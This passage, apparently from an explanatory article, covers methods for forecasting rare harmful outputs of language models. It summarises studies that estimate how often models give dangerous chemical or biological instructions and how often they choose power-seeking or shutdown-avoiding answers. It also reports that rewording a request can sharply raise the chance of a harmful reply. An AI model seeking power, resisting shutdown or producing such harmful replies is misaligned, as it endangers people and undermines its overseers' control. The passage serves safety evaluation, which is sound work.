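For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in magnitude by a third, and the forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again each time the queries become ten times rarer.

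| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the curve to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once. This risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

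### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The table shows the average error as a factor, calculated from the reported logarithmic errors. The simpler method assumes that the scores of all queries, not just the highest, follow a normal distribution.

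| Forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behavior frequency | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a 50-fold error could still be small in absolute terms. The average absolute error in worst-query risk was below two percentage points, and about 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are usually worse for safety than overestimates, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

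These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The worst-query forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would exceed a 50% elicitation probability.

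They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, the worst-query forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. An agent's choices in a real task may differ from its answers to such questions.

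The largest scale checked was about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries depends on the line staying straight well beyond that. The line is also based on only ten queries, so a different test set can give quite a different forecast.

### Cheaper estimates and longer tasks

Sampling thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful replies more common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. A harmful reply that is 2,000 times less likely from the original counts as 1/2,000 of a reply. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

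Their results also show that checking one reply per request can miss many failures. Given 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely text. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Rewording a request can also raise the risk of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

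Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was easier than forecasting for a real release, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would usually put different wordings of the same request in both.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events nobody observed in development are likely to become prominent in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate very small probabilities and suggests using the estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

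Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and left agents to later work. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents. It splits training tasks into a small group for fitting the forecast and a large group that stands in for deployment, then trains the agent so that the forecast from the small group predicts the worst case in the large one. This could make forecasts more accurate for tasks like those used in training, but an agent that fails predictably may still be unsafe.

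### Sampling, severity and new versions

Both methods describe only the distribution the testers sampled. If the 1,000 billing sessions came from volunteers, the 0.5% applies to volunteers. Sessions also need to be independent. If one customer's unusual file causes the same failure four times, that kind of failure no longer counts as a one-off, although no other customer may ever trigger it. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, but warn that attackers may adapt and that users may use a model in new ways.

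Neither method measures severity. A misspelled street name and a deleted customer database each add one to the number of kinds of failure seen once, and Jones and colleagues record only whether a behavior occurred. Testers can apply the Good–Turing estimate to severe failures alone, but if they have seen none, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. Lee and Böhme replace a count of zero with one, which would give 0.1% for 1,000 sessions, while the rule for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

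Forecasts of a named behavior make it easier to concentrate on severe failures because testers choose the behavior, but they have to think of it first. The Good–Turing estimate also covers failures that nobody has thought of, but doesn't identify them.

Both calculations also have to start again when the model changes. Suppose the developers replace the billing agent's model after 800 of the 1,000 sessions. Only the last 200 come from the new version, and if three kinds of failure appear once in those, the estimate is 1.5%. That is three times the earlier estimate, but the new version may be no worse, since a shorter test leaves more kinds unseen. Combining the two sets could hide the change, because a kind that appeared once in each version would count as seen twice and drop out of the estimate.

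Fuzzing has a similar remedy. Lee and Böhme describe a "reset" estimator that counts only inputs generated since the fuzzer last changed its starting inputs. Its estimates are sometimes too low.

Testers forecasting rare behavior can reuse their queries for each new version if people's use of the system hasn't changed, but they have to measure the elicitation probabilities again. With 1,000 queries and 100 attempts at each, this takes 100,000 runs per version. If an agent takes ten minutes per task, one copy running day and night would need almost two years. About 17 copies could finish in six weeks, the time between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.
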